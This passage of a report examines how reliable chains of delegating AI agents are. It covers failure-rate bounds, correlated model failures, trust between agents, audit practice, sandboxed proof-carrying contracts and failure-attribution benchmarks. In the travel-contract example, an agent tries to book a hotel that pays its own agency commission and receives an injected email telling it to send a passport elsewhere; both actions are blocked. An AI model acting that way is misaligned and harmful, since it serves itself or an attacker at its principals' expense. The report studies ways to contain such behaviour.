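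The same product often appears as a failure rate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives the formula *V*_d = 1 − (1 − *V*₁)^*d* for a chain of *d* agents, where *V*₁ is the probability that a single agent returns a wrong result under attack. This formula has the same form as the one for intent lost per hop. If *V*₁ is 5 per cent, a chain of ten agents fails 40.1 per cent of the time.

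The formula holds if the agents' errors are independent, every agent has the same error rate, and no agent corrects an earlier agent's mistake. Huang and colleagues found in their records of whole runs that agents do sometimes correct each other's errors. If only the third assumption fails, the formula still gives an upper limit on the chain's failure rate. Maloyan calls the formula a coarse bound and "not a universal law for arbitrary agent chains".

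### Four bounds for three safety layers

Better information about overlap gives better bounds. Bensalem and colleagues work this out for a single robot that visits residents in a care home. Its plans pass through three safety layers. One checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules, another checks that the robot is certified for the conditions, and the last controls its movements. The layers have illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92.

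| Bound | Information it needs | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B1: the three success rates added together, minus 2 | Each layer's own success rate | 0.770 |
| B2: B1 plus the rates at which each pair of layers fails together | Joint records for every pair | 0.830 |
| B3: 1 minus the probability that at least one layer fails | The same, plus how often all three fail together | 0.826 |
| B4: the chain rule | Each layer's success rate on plans that the earlier layers handled correctly | 0.857 |

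B1 is the Fréchet–Hoeffding floor for three parties. The simple product would be 0.787.

Bensalem and colleagues present B2 as a lower bound, but in their own example it is higher than B3, which is exact. When all three layers fail on the same plan, B2 subtracts that plan three times, once per layer, and adds it back three times, once per pair, so the plan counts as safe. In the example each pair fails together on 2 per cent of plans, so all three fail together on at most 2 per cent, and a sound version of B2 would be 0.81.

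B3 and B4 are both exact, so they should agree. They differ because their inputs are inconsistent with each other. The failure rates used for B3 imply that the second layer succeeds on 91.6 per cent of the plans that the first layer handled correctly, but B4 uses 94 per cent. A company could easily make this mistake with real data, for example by taking the pairwise failures from one set of runs and the conditional rates from another.

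It is also hard to make up for one weak layer by improving the others. If the second layer's rate drops to 0.75, B1 falls from 0.770 to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73. A weak freight agent in the purchasing chain would have the same effect, although Bensalem and colleagues leave chains of several agents as an open problem.

### Shared failures help a chain and hurt a check

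Bensalem and colleagues also observe that layers built on the same language model may all fail at once, and conclude that assuming independence then makes the calculation too pessimistic. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that the error "runs against the operator". Both claims are right because they concern different arrangements.

A chain succeeds only if every party in it succeeds. Suppose B and C each fail on 5 per cent of orders. If their failures are independent, both succeed on 90.25 per cent of orders, which is the product of their success rates. If they always fail on the same orders, both succeed on 95 per cent, because C's failures affect only orders that B has already spoiled. The product is therefore a cautious estimate for the pair when their failures tend to overlap.

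Suppose B's company has two agents check every laboratory report for forgery, and each misses 5 per cent of forgeries. A forged report gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 25 out of 10,000 forged reports get through. If the two have the same blind spots, up to 500 do, as many as with one agent.

Positive dependence between two agents raises the probability that both succeed and the probability that both fail by the same amount, the covariance of their successes. If each agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, positive dependence can raise the probability that both succeed from 90.25 to as much as 95 per cent, and the probability that both fail from 0.25 to as much as 5 per cent, a twentyfold increase. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove both results, although they sometimes treat the product as unsafe in general, including in one of their registered hypotheses.

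For chains of three or more parties, Maloyan notes that pairwise correlations don't determine whether the product of the success rates is too high or too low. Suppose that out of 100 orders, three parties all fail on 28, and each party alone fails on another 24. Each party then succeeds on 48 orders. Any two succeed together on 24, slightly more than the 23 that independence predicts, so every pair is positively correlated. Yet all three never succeed on the same order, while the product predicts that they will on 11. The product doesn't overestimate the chain's success rate if each party's success tends to coincide with the success of everyone after it, which is a stronger condition than correlation between pairs.

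Voting, like double-checking, helps less when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Maloyan uses the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that a majority vote becomes almost certainly right as more members join, provided that each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Under those conditions, three reviewers who are each right 95 per cent of the time would reach 99.3 per cent by majority vote, but they would stay at 95 per cent if they shared every blind spot.

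### How often two copies of a model fail together

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this overlap in a preprint from August 2026. In each of the 18,000 missions in their main experiment, one agent handed work to another. The missions were retail and financial tasks such as order arithmetic, refund rules, transaction limits and watchlist screening. Fixed code, not a language model, scored each agent. The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b, an open model from Mistral. The second ran another copy of that model, Mistral's smaller ministral-8b, or Google's gemma-3-12b-it, with 6,000 missions for each.

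| Second agent | Its failure rate | Missions on which both failed | Both failed, as a share of missions with any failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| ministral-8b | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded. If the failures were independent, the ratio would be 1.

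Both copies failed on 36.3 per cent of missions, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were independent, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. But the pair did far better as a chain than multiplying their separate success rates predicts, with both copies succeeding on 59.7 per cent of missions rather than 38.1. The chain rule instead uses the second copy's success rate on missions where the first had succeeded, which was 98.6 per cent, compared with only 62.9 per cent over all missions.

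A bad handoff could account for some of the overlap, because the second agent works from whatever the first one sends. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested agents that worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. The overlap was still there, so handoffs can't explain all of it. In one of these arrangements, only one of the three workers changed model between conditions. The other two always ran the same model, and their overlap stayed the same in all fifteen comparisons, so it is unlikely that something else, such as a difference in the tasks, produced the main result.

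Changing the second agent's model reduced the association between the two agents' failures in all six comparisons, across three arrangements, but the failures were still far from independent. Mistral-small and Gemma failed together on 33.1 per cent of missions, more than twice the 14 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

Changing the vendor made no consistent difference once the models already differed. Bhardwaj and colleagues had registered a prediction that overlap in failures would fall with a different model and fall again with a different vendor, but the second drop did not appear. The two Mistral models even shared a smaller proportion of their failures than Mistral and Gemma did, mainly because ministral-8b is weaker and failed alone on 757 missions, compared with 225 for Gemma. The odds ratio is less affected by such differences in skill, and on that measure the main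 experiment found no clear difference between the vendors. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose the odds ratio as their main measure for this prediction after seeing the data.

The experiment included only one substitute from the same vendor and one from another, which is too little to guide purchasing. The substitutes also differed in ability, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of switching models from the effect of using a better or worse one. All the main models are mid-sized and well behind the frontier of late 2026. Varun Bhardwaj is affiliated with Qualixar, which develops the certification software that the paper evaluates. The team fixed its main hypotheses in advance and released its scoring code, which helps, but other groups would need to repeat the experiment with stronger models and other tasks.

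If the firm pays for an independent check on B's work, it should ask which model the checker runs. A checker from another company may run the same model as B, and an Agent Card doesn't have to list the model. A check that uses no language model, if one exists, is probably better still. Bensalem and colleagues recommend something similar for their robot, whose movement controls can depend on a separate model of its dynamics.

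### A floor from joint runs

The product needs independence, and the floor from separate rates is often too low to be useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a certificate in between, which uses records of how often the parties succeed together:

1. Run the parties on the same missions and record which of them succeed on each.
2. Count how often each party succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together and, if possible, how often each group of three does.
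3. Put a margin of error around every count, wide enough that all the margins are right at once with 95 per cent confidence.
4. List every possible pattern of success and failure. Four parties have 16.
5. Search for the set of probabilities for these patterns that fits all the margins and makes "everyone succeeds" as unlikely as possible. That lowest value is the certified floor.

The last step is a linear program, a calculation that finds the smallest value of a sum when the constraints are also sums. If every margin of error is correct, the true probabilities are among the candidates it searches, so the true success rate can't be lower than the floor. The method makes no assumption about how the parties' failures are related.

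Knowing how often each pair of agents succeeds together can give a stronger guarantee than knowing only their separate success rates. Suppose three agents each succeed on 600 of the same 1,000 missions. These rates alone don't guarantee that all three ever succeed on the same mission. Now suppose that every pair succeeds together on 465 missions. The first agent then shares 465 of its 600 successes with the second agent and 465 with the third. These add up to 930, which is 330 more than 600, so all three must succeed together on at least 330 missions.

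In a secondary experiment outside the 18,000, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried the method on four copies of one model that worked separately on 717 missions. All four succeeded on 53.3 per cent of the missions. The certified lower bound on the probability that all four succeed was 0.2455 using counts for single agents and pairs, and 0.4116 after adding counts for the four groups of three. Without any margin of error, the larger set of counts would have put that probability between 0.527 and 0.534, so most of the gap between 0.41 and 0.53 comes from having only 717 missions.

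If someone has a record of the whole chain's runs, counting its successes is simpler, and would give a floor of about 0.50 for these 717 missions. The linear program is useful when nobody has that record. The computation it needs doubles with every party added, because the number of patterns does. Four parties are easy to handle, but fifty would have more than a quadrillion patterns.

### Why more data can make a certificate worse

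Statisticians often handle dependence by fitting a model of it. In a common model, failures are partly due to a hidden factor that affects all the parties, such as the difficulty of a mission. The analyst estimates the strength of this factor from the data, calculates how often all the parties succeed, and subtracts a margin for sampling error.

For the three agents above, this model predicts that all three succeed together on 392 missions in 1,000. Another distribution has exactly the same single and pairwise counts but only 330 joint successes, so data on single agents and pairs can't distinguish the two. If the true count is 330, more missions shrink the margin around 392 but don't correct the model's error of 62 missions. The margin may happen to include 330 when the sample is small, but not when it is large.

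Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this case 200 times at each sample size. A lower bound with 95 per cent confidence should be at or below the truth in about 190 of the 200 runs. The fitted model's bound was at or below the truth in 72 runs with 250 missions, 14 with 500, 6 with 1,000 and 2 with 2,000. When they drew the data from the fitted model itself, its bound was at or below the truth in 94 to 96 per cent of runs, as it should be. The linear program's lower bound was at or below the truth in every run in both cases, but it is more cautious than necessary.

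The fitted model serves only as a diagnostic. If its estimate is far above the certified floor, it may be worth collecting more joint counts.

### What ends a certificate

Like other certificates based on test runs, this one is no longer valid when the task mix, the models or the chain changes. A new task mix alone can change the success rate a lot. Suppose a chain succeeds on 97 per cent of mainland deliveries and 60 per cent of island ones. If one order in ten is for an island, the chain succeeds on 93.3 per cent overall. If island orders grow to half of the total, it succeeds on 78.5 per cent.

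Upgrading one agent can also change another's success rate. In the main experiment, mistral-small-24b failed 37.2 per cent of its missions when it took over from another copy of itself. In a smaller test with 1,901 missions, it took over from xAI's grok-4.5 and failed only 5.9 per cent. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference to cleaner input. A cheaper upstream model could have the opposite effect, and C's company would then see its success rate fall without having changed anything. Bensalem and colleagues say the contracts themselves can carry over after a model update, but someone has to estimate all the probabilities again from new runs.

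Bhardwaj and colleagues don't know how quickly a certificate weakens as conditions drift away from the test. The calculations also assume that missions are independent draws from one fixed mix. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that agents' records meet this assumption, because each step depends on the context before it and the same instruction can produce different plans. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for dependence between missions in their own data and found little. When they recalculated the floors as if they had a third fewer missions, none moved by more than 2.69 percentage points. But their missions were short and separate, so dependence was less likely than it would be for an agent that carries memory from one order to the next.

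### Who could collect the joint runs?

Calculating the certified floor requires counts of joint successes, but in the purchasing chain each company normally knows only its own results. To get those counts, each company would only have to share a list of order numbers marked "succeeded" or "failed", not its messages, prices or prompts. A neutral party could collect the lists, or B's company could, since it deals with both sides. C would have to work from B's real messages in these runs, because its results on tidy test orders wouldn't show how it performs in this chain.

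Partial sharing helps too, because the linear program can use counts from different sets of runs as long as they come from the same task mix. Suppose A, B and C each succeed on 950 orders in 1,000. The firm and B's company compare records and find that A and B both succeed on 930. B's company and C's company find the same for B and C. Then A fails on at most 20 of the orders where B succeeds, and so does C, so all three succeed on at least 910 orders. Their separate rates alone would guarantee only 850. The firm and C's company don't need to exchange records. This example leaves out margins of error, which would lower the figure for any realistic number of orders.

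The companies may not want to share even this much. B's company might not want the firm to know its failure rate, and C's company may have many customers with different task mixes. Each company would also be assessing its own work. A related weakness, which Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, is that a table of results looks the same whether the parties ran as a chain or someone assembled it from separate tests. Their software therefore uses the more cautious floor unless a user declares that the chain ran from end to end, and it can't check whether that declaration is true.

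On its own, the firm can keep score of its orders. Bhardwaj and colleagues adapt a betting test that needs only the chain's final result for each order and assumes nothing about how the agents' failures are related. The firm starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the chain succeeds on at most 80 per cent of orders. If the bet is tuned to a chain that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, each success multiplies the stake by 1.125 and each failure halves it. The firm can reject the claim if the stake reaches 20. If the claim is true, the chance of rejecting it is at most 5 per cent, however often the firm checks the results and whenever it stops. In simulations of chains that succeeded on exactly 80 per cent of orders, the highest false rejection rate was 4.71 per cent.

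Twenty-six successful orders in a row would be enough. To meet a higher standard and show that the chain succeeds on more than 95 per cent of orders, with a bet tuned to a success rate of 99 per cent, the firm would need 73 in a row. That is about six years of monthly orders, and the companies will probably have changed their models many times by then. The chain could also get worse after passing the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues fed one certified process 340 consecutive failures, and the certificate correctly stayed in place, because it records only that the stake once reached the threshold. The firm would have to start a new test after every known change, and B's company may not announce its changes.

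The test also counts only results the firm can see, so 26 orders could appear successful even if each one leaked the customer list.

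## Can a delegator rely on work it did not see?

A delegator can rely on work it did not see if it tests the result itself, if it trusts someone else's check of one clearly stated property, or if software it trusts blocked every action that would have broken the agreement. If a firm delegates to agent B, which then delegates to C, a freight agent, the firm can't rely on C's work just because it trusts B and B trusts C. The firm may know that B buys good helmets, but that is no evidence that B can judge a freight agent.

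### Why trust doesn't pass along

If trust were transitive, B could add C to the parties A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. Christianson and Harbison objected to this in *Why isn't trust transitive?* (1997), a position paper on computer security. They argued that nobody has to accept transitivity, and that proofs of it usually depend on unpalatable logical assumptions.

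In *Living in an Impossible World*, Christianson (2013) describes a case where Bob trusts Carol to service his car and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob honestly recommends Carol because she has always done excellent work for him. But Carol takes special care of Bob's car because she would like to go out with him, so Alice gets worse service. C's company might similarly give its best carriers to B's company because it is a large customer. B's good experience would then be a poor guide to how C treats an order of seventy helmets.

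Christianson also shows where an attempted proof that trust is transitive breaks down. In his model, A trusts B about a statement X if A comes to believe X whenever A believes that B says X. Suppose that A trusts B about X, B trusts C about X, and C says X to A. The attempted proof is that B would believe X if B heard what C said, so A should believe it too. This argument never uses the assumption that B is honest, which suggests that it is flawed. The mistake is to assume that C's words mean the same to B as they do to A.

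In Christianson's counterexample, Carol keeps a back-up copy of Bob's key. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key, while Alice thinks she has seen the key. Christianson concludes that Bob and Carol have deceived Alice, but that Bob hasn't betrayed her trust, because he hasn't said anything to her or to anyone else. In the purchasing chain, B and C might have agreed that "confirmed" means the carrier has provisionally reserved a slot. If B forwarded C's message to A unchanged, A would think C had booked a van.

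### Building transitivity for one property

A chain does not need trust to be transitive in general, because A can trust B about a statement that concerns C, such as "C has booked a van for 2 March, and the carrier has confirmed it in writing". A then needs to trust only B, about one fact whose meaning they have agreed. C can vouch to B for the same kind of fact about a fourth agent, G. This kind of guarantee can pass through any number of agents if each one means the same thing by it and can check it.

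Christianson also separates trust from reliance. If A relies on B and B relies on C, then A relies on C, whether A knows it or not. The philosophical essay *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* likewise treats reliance as transitive in fact. But A can rely on C without trusting C if A can check the work. In Christianson's example, Bob issues a security certificate after Carol has run the required tests. The tests are public, so Alice can repeat them, or have somebody she trusts repeat them, without hearing of Carol.

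He also mentions a version of trust that is transitive, called Trust*, in which parties underwrite one another. Alice can act on Bob's word because someone has agreed to bear the loss if Bob is wrong. That may be enough for a freight bill, but if the customer list leaked, compensation would not make it secret again.

### Signed reports about the next agent

Tomašev and colleagues expect that A will often be unable to monitor C directly. They propose that B monitor C, write and sign a summary, and include it in its own status updates. Their sample report lists a completed sub-task, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. If C delegated to G, C would report on G in the same way, and B could pass on C's signed report along with its own.

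As with a token, the signature establishes only who signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. If the report includes a hash of the carrier's confirmation, A can later check whether a document B produces is the one the report referred to. A has to trust B for everything else. B may not have looked at C's work, or may have tested the wrong thing or left out the failures. A also can't interpret a score of 0.87 without knowing what B measured.

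Suppose C gets 50 of 1,000 bookings wrong. If B checks them and rejects 40 of the wrong ones, it passes 960 up the chain with its signature, and about 1 per cent of those are wrong. If B's software signs and passes on all 1,000 without checking them, the signatures are just as valid, but 5 per cent of the bookings are wrong.

A therefore has to judge how well B checks C's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. With C's cooperation, the certifier could plant faulty bookings and count how many B catches. They also recommend "contract-first decomposition", which means splitting a task until somebody can verify each piece. For example, "find a reputable supplier" might become "find a supplier on this list with a laboratory report less than a year old". B can check exactly whether a supplier meets the second instruction, but a supplier that meets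 it could still be disreputable.

B can sometimes use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a fact without revealing the evidence. For example, B could prove that the supplier's quote is at most 25 euros a helmet without naming the supplier. A forged quote would also pass unless the proof covers the supplier's signature.

### What auditors do about subcontractors

Companies that sell online services already use SOC 2 reports to pass assurance along chains. An independent accountant examines a company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality, following standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company gives the report to its customers.

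If B's company depends on C's company, the report can treat C's company in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the relevant controls at C's company, which has to cooperate and sign its own statement about them. Under the carve-out method, the report leaves those controls out and lists the ones B's company assumes C's company has. The auditor still examines how B's company monitors C's.

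A carve-out is a written residual assumption. To discharge it, the firm has to get the SOC 2 report on C's company, compare it with the list and check that it covers the same months. That report may carve out G's company in turn. If the firm reads only the auditor's favourable opinion on B's company, it can easily miss that nobody has examined the freight agent.

Signed reports between agents could borrow the SOC 2 practice of naming what the checker left out. In its update, B might say that it checked the price and delivery date but relied on C for the carrier's insurance. However, SOC 2 covers a company's controls, which auditors usually test on samples from a past period, so a clean report doesn't show that C booked today's van correctly.

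### Testing the result

Where the firm can test the result itself, it doesn't need B's opinion of C. Tomašev and colleagues consider direct testing feasible when the outcome is available, not too complex and not a matter of taste, and the delegator has the skill, tools and authority to judge it. When the helmets arrive, the firm can count them, add up the invoices and check the date, even if it has never heard of C.

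Checking that the helmets meet the safety standard is harder, because an impact test ruins the helmet and the firm can test only a few. If seven of the seventy are faulty and the firm tests five, it has a 58 per cent chance of missing all seven. Sampling works better against a forged laboratory report, because one test may be enough if the whole batch is bad. But the result comes after delivery, so the firm should hold back payment until it has the result.

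A test of the helmets cannot show whether the customer list stayed with B. If two orders differed only in that B sent the list to C in one of them, the same helmets would arrive on the same day with the same invoice, and any test of the delivery would give the same result. A final test also cannot show whether B compared suppliers, tried to exceed its spending limit or read the laboratory report before ordering.

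Even a complete record of B's messages might not show whether the list leaked, because an ordinary-looking order could encode customers' names. Under a strict definition, the list is secret from C if C would have received the same messages had the list been different. The helmet sizes fail that test because B worked them out from the list, so the firm has to decide which facts drawn from the list B may pass on. It could also plant an invented customer in the list, with an email address it gives to nobody else. A message to that address would be strong evidence of a leak, but the absence of one would be little evidence that the list stayed secret.

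### Proof before each action

The firm could instead require software that blocks bad actions before they happen, as D's payment cap does for a single property. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a preprint from October 2026, extends this approach to any condition that the parties can write in a formal language.

A contract in this scheme covers a set of records, such as money committed and documents disclosed, and sets conditions that must hold at every instant. It specifies which tools the agent may call and which records the agent may see, and it can also set a goal that triggers payment when met. Each tool has a model, which must describe every state the records might pass through during a call, including those caused by timeouts, failures and changes that other people make.

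The agent works inside the Airlock, a sandbox that is its only route to the outside world. The Airlock also holds whatever the contract places in its custody, such as money or a passport. Anyone may host it. Its software is open, and both parties use remote attestation, in which the machine's hardware signs a description of the software it has loaded, to confirm that the right version is running. Each tool call then goes through these steps:

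1. The agent chooses a tool and an input, and supplies a proof that the call is safe.
2. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish, using the contract, the tool's model and what the agent could see.
3. A small program checks the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the call. If not, nothing runs and the agent gets an error message.

Write *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) for "the model allows state *s*′ during a call with input *i* that starts in state *s*", and *C*(*s*′) for "*s*′ meets the contract's conditions". For every starting state *s* that meets the conditions and matches what the agent can see, the proof must establish two facts:

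- there is at least one *s*′ for which *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds;
- every *s*′ for which *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds also satisfies *C*(*s*′).

The second fact ensures that the call is safe, and the first rules out calls that the model doesn't cover. Without the first, such a call would pass automatically, because a model that allows no states contains no bad ones. The Airlock continues its own control steps while the agent prepares a proof, so the proof must also cover an agreed number of those steps. The contract becomes active only in a state that meets the conditions, and every later step preserves them, so they hold throughout.

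The agent can choose how to meet a condition. For example, it may split a budget of 2,000 euros between payments however it likes, provided it proves that each payment keeps the total within budget. The agent has to find the proof, which can be difficult, but the Airlock can easily check it and so doesn't have to trust the agent.

### The travel contract

In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. Commitments must not exceed 2,000 euros including fees, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, which both sides agreed on at signing. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee.

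In the illustrative session, the agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. It asks for a rating and gets 5. Asking again doesn't help, because the Airlock has recorded the first answer. The agent then books a hotel rated 8. Later, it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and that call fails too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the commission or the fraud, because neither the first booking nor the passport transfer has a valid proof. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

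The guarantee assumes nothing about the agent's behaviour, so it covers any agent, including one that an attacker controls or that works for the other side. It does require isolation, meaning that the agent can affect the world only through calls the Airlock makes for it. A tool can then do the same things whichever agent asks, so it needs only one careful examination. If the agent also had its own login to the mailbox, the tools' models would have to cover everything any agent might do there, and it might be impossible to prove any call safe.

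### Combining tools that people checked separately

Proving things about every tool again for each contract would take a lot of work, so the paper groups tools into capability modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. Each module comes with models, an account of what its records mean in the world, and a description of what may change while the module is idle. For example, the payment module's description must allow for a merchant charging for an earlier payment during a hotel booking.

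A theorem shows that the separate guarantees carry over to the combination when the payment module's guarantee already covers everything a combined call does to the payment side, and the booking module's guarantee does the same for the booking side. This form of rely-guarantee reasoning addresses the prepaid account that B and C shared, where C's freight booking could leave too little money for the helmets. If the goods module's description assumed that nobody else touched the balance, the freight module would break that assumption and the theorem wouldn't apply. Even with the theorem, somebody has to notice that the two modules share an account, and the contract has to set a total budget.

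### What the parties still have to trust

The parties no longer need to trust the agent, but they still need to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the models of the tools. The records must also match what actually happens. For example, if a payment service charged more than its instructions allow, spending would exceed the budget while the records stayed within it. The paper proposes a tree that lists every such assumption and whether the parties prove it, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk by testing or monitoring, or accept the risk.

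A contract can also fail to capture what the parties wanted. One that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, would allow a useless trip. A hotel could write its description to get a good rating from the language model. And if the agent runs on an outside company's model, that company receives whatever the agent sees, which could break the firm's rule about the customer list before B calls any tool.

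The researchers have checked their proofs by machine, but they leave it to future work to measure whether agents can find the required proofs in time and at a reasonable cost. The three approaches would serve the firm's wishes as follows:

| What the firm wants | Signed reports from B | The firm's own final test | Proof before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending of at most 2,000 euros | Depends on B adding up correctly | Reveals an overspend afterwards | Prevents an overspend if every payment goes through the Airlock |
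| The customer list goes no further than B | B vouches for its own conduct | Can't show it | Works if the Airlock controls every route out, including the model provider |
| The helmets meet the standard | Depends on how B checked the laboratory report | Reveals faults in the helmets tested | Shows only that an agreed document or expert confirmed it |

### What a chain of such contracts would need

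The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves subcontracts and agents that share resources to a second paper, but its definitions indicate what a chain would need. Suppose B's agent works in an Airlock under a contract with the firm and wants to hire C. Hiring would be another tool, so it would need a model of everything C might do. If C can spend any amount, B can't prove that hiring C is safe. But if C works in its own Airlock under a contract that caps freight at 300 euros, the model can leave out higher amounts. With 1,680 euros already committed, the total is at most 1,980, and B only has to prove that this is within the firm's ceiling.

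Somebody also has to check C's Airlock. If B's company did this, the firm would again have to trust B's company's report. The hiring tool could instead have B's Airlock verify C's by remote attestation before placing the order. Because the firm has already verified B's Airlock, it could then rely on C's without trusting either company to report honestly. C's Airlock could check G's in the same way. This would make one narrow property transitive, namely that known software guards every hop. However, a flaw in that software, or in the hardware that attests to it, could expose every hop at once.

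An Airlock runs one operation at a time, so if the call that hires C lasted until C finished, B couldn't do anything else in the meantime. The call would have to return at once and leave C working in the background. B's later proofs would then have to allow for whatever C might still spend, most simply by counting the full 300 euros as committed from the start. C's contract should also end early enough for B to find another carrier before B's own deadline.

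Two delegates with one budget would be harder to handle. If B hired E and F to look for the same boots, their spending would affect the same balance, so the theorem about separate modules wouldn't cover them. B would have to split the budget, or both Airlocks would need a shared ledger. Even a complete chain of contracts wouldn't make C book a van, because the guarantee only prevents forbidden outcomes and ensures that the contract ends by its deadline.

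### Parts for an unknown car

Each contract in such a chain would come with its own assumptions, and somebody would have to check them against the rest of the chain. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, has a procedure for this. A supplier may develop a part, such as a microcontroller, without knowing which car it will go into. The standard calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier documents what it assumes the car will require of the part and provide to it. The company that builds the part into a car must then establish that each assumption holds there. If one doesn't, somebody has to change the car or the part, or show that the difference does no harm.

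For example, a supplier might assume that if its microcontroller freezes, a separate circuit will restart it within 100 milliseconds. If the car's circuit takes 250 milliseconds, the combination may be unsafe even if both parts work as documented. The supplier couldn't have found this problem because it had never seen the car.

C's company could sell its freight agent on similar terms, with a list of assumptions about accurate weights, mainland addresses and a maximum load. B's company would check the list before using the agent. A car maker can go through the assumptions before production starts, but B might choose a freight agent within seconds, so software would have to do the checking. Software cannot easily confirm some assumptions, such as "a person reviews unusual orders". B's company would have to check those in advance, so B could choose only among freight agents that its company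 had already examined.

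## Can anyone tell which agent caused a failure?

Given the complete record of a run, the better methods identify the right agent about two-thirds of the time and the right step about one-third of the time. Those figures come from test systems in which one team could read everything, which nobody can do in the purchasing chain. Some failures also have no single cause. The question matters even if the firm doesn't want to blame anyone, because it has to know what to change before the next order.

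Researchers use the term failure attribution for finding out which agent, and which of its steps, made a run fail. Sorting failures into types, as the MAST taxonomy does, is a separate task. The evidence for attribution is the trace, the run's record of messages, tool calls and results.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause of a failed run as its earliest decisive error. An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if correcting it, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would make the run succeed.

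Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the decisive step, the earliest one after which every possible continuation of the run ends in failure. They don't count a mistake as decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a later verifier should notice but doesn't, the decisive step is the verifier's.

Different companies can be responsible under these definitions. Suppose B miscopies the weights from the supplier's data sheet and sends C half the true figure. C is supposed to check the weights against the data sheet, but skips this step and books a parcel service. The carrier reweighs the boxes and charges 500 euros, whereas a pallet service would have cost 290. The helmets cost 1,680 euros, so the purchase comes to 2,180 euros instead of 1,970 and exceeds the firm's ceiling of 2,000. Correcting either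 B's message or C's booking would have kept the purchase within the ceiling. B acted first, so B is responsible under the first definition. C is responsible under the second, because the purchase could still have succeeded until C booked without checking.

If C's company never agreed to check weights, the second definition also identifies B as the cause, although no agent did anything differently. The two companies could therefore agree on every event in the trace and still disagree about the cause, because they read their contract differently.

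Zhang and colleagues' definition is also ambiguous. They write that the steps after a correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means only that later agents respond to the corrected message, a second, unrelated mistake can still make the run fail, and then the first mistake isn't decisive. If it means that the analyst also repairs later mistakes, correcting the first mistake will almost always rescue the run, so the decisive error will almost always be the first one. Chen and colleagues' formula covers every valid continuation and doesn't mention roles. A language model can produce almost any output, so there is nearly always some unlikely continuation in which an agent notices the error. Under the formula, failure therefore becomes inevitable only once the money has gone, so in practice their definition relies mostly on its condition about roles.

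### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The runs come from 127 multi-agent systems. Software assembled 126 of these, each for a single question, and the other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The questions came from two public tests of general assistants, and answering them typically took web searches and several steps of reasoning.

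Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels. Each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels, and they discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed. Nobody reran the systems with the corrections made, so the labels are careful judgements about what a correction would have done.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until the model found a mistake, and by repeatedly asking which half of the log contained the mistake. Averaged over all conditions, the best scores were 53.5 per cent for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the decisive step. These scores came from different methods, although the paper's abstract attributes both to "the best method". Reading the whole log at once gave the best score for agents but was worse than random guessing on steps. Reading one step at a time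 gave the best score for steps but did much worse on agents. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

### How much the scores have improved

In August 2026, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues claimed a new record on the Who&When short logs in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. The short logs have at most 10 steps, and the long ones, all from Magentic-One, have up to 130. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model wasn't told the right answer to the original question.

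| Method | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log at once (2026) | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Bakish and colleagues' graph (2026) | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

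Most of the improvement on short logs came from the newer model, and the graph added 8.8 percentage points to accuracy on steps. The previous record was 51.6 per cent, so the new one is higher by four or five correct answers out of 125. On the long logs, the score of 29.3 per cent only equals those of two earlier methods. One older method, FAMAS, reached 41.4 per cent there, but it used the right answer to the question and reran each failed task many times.

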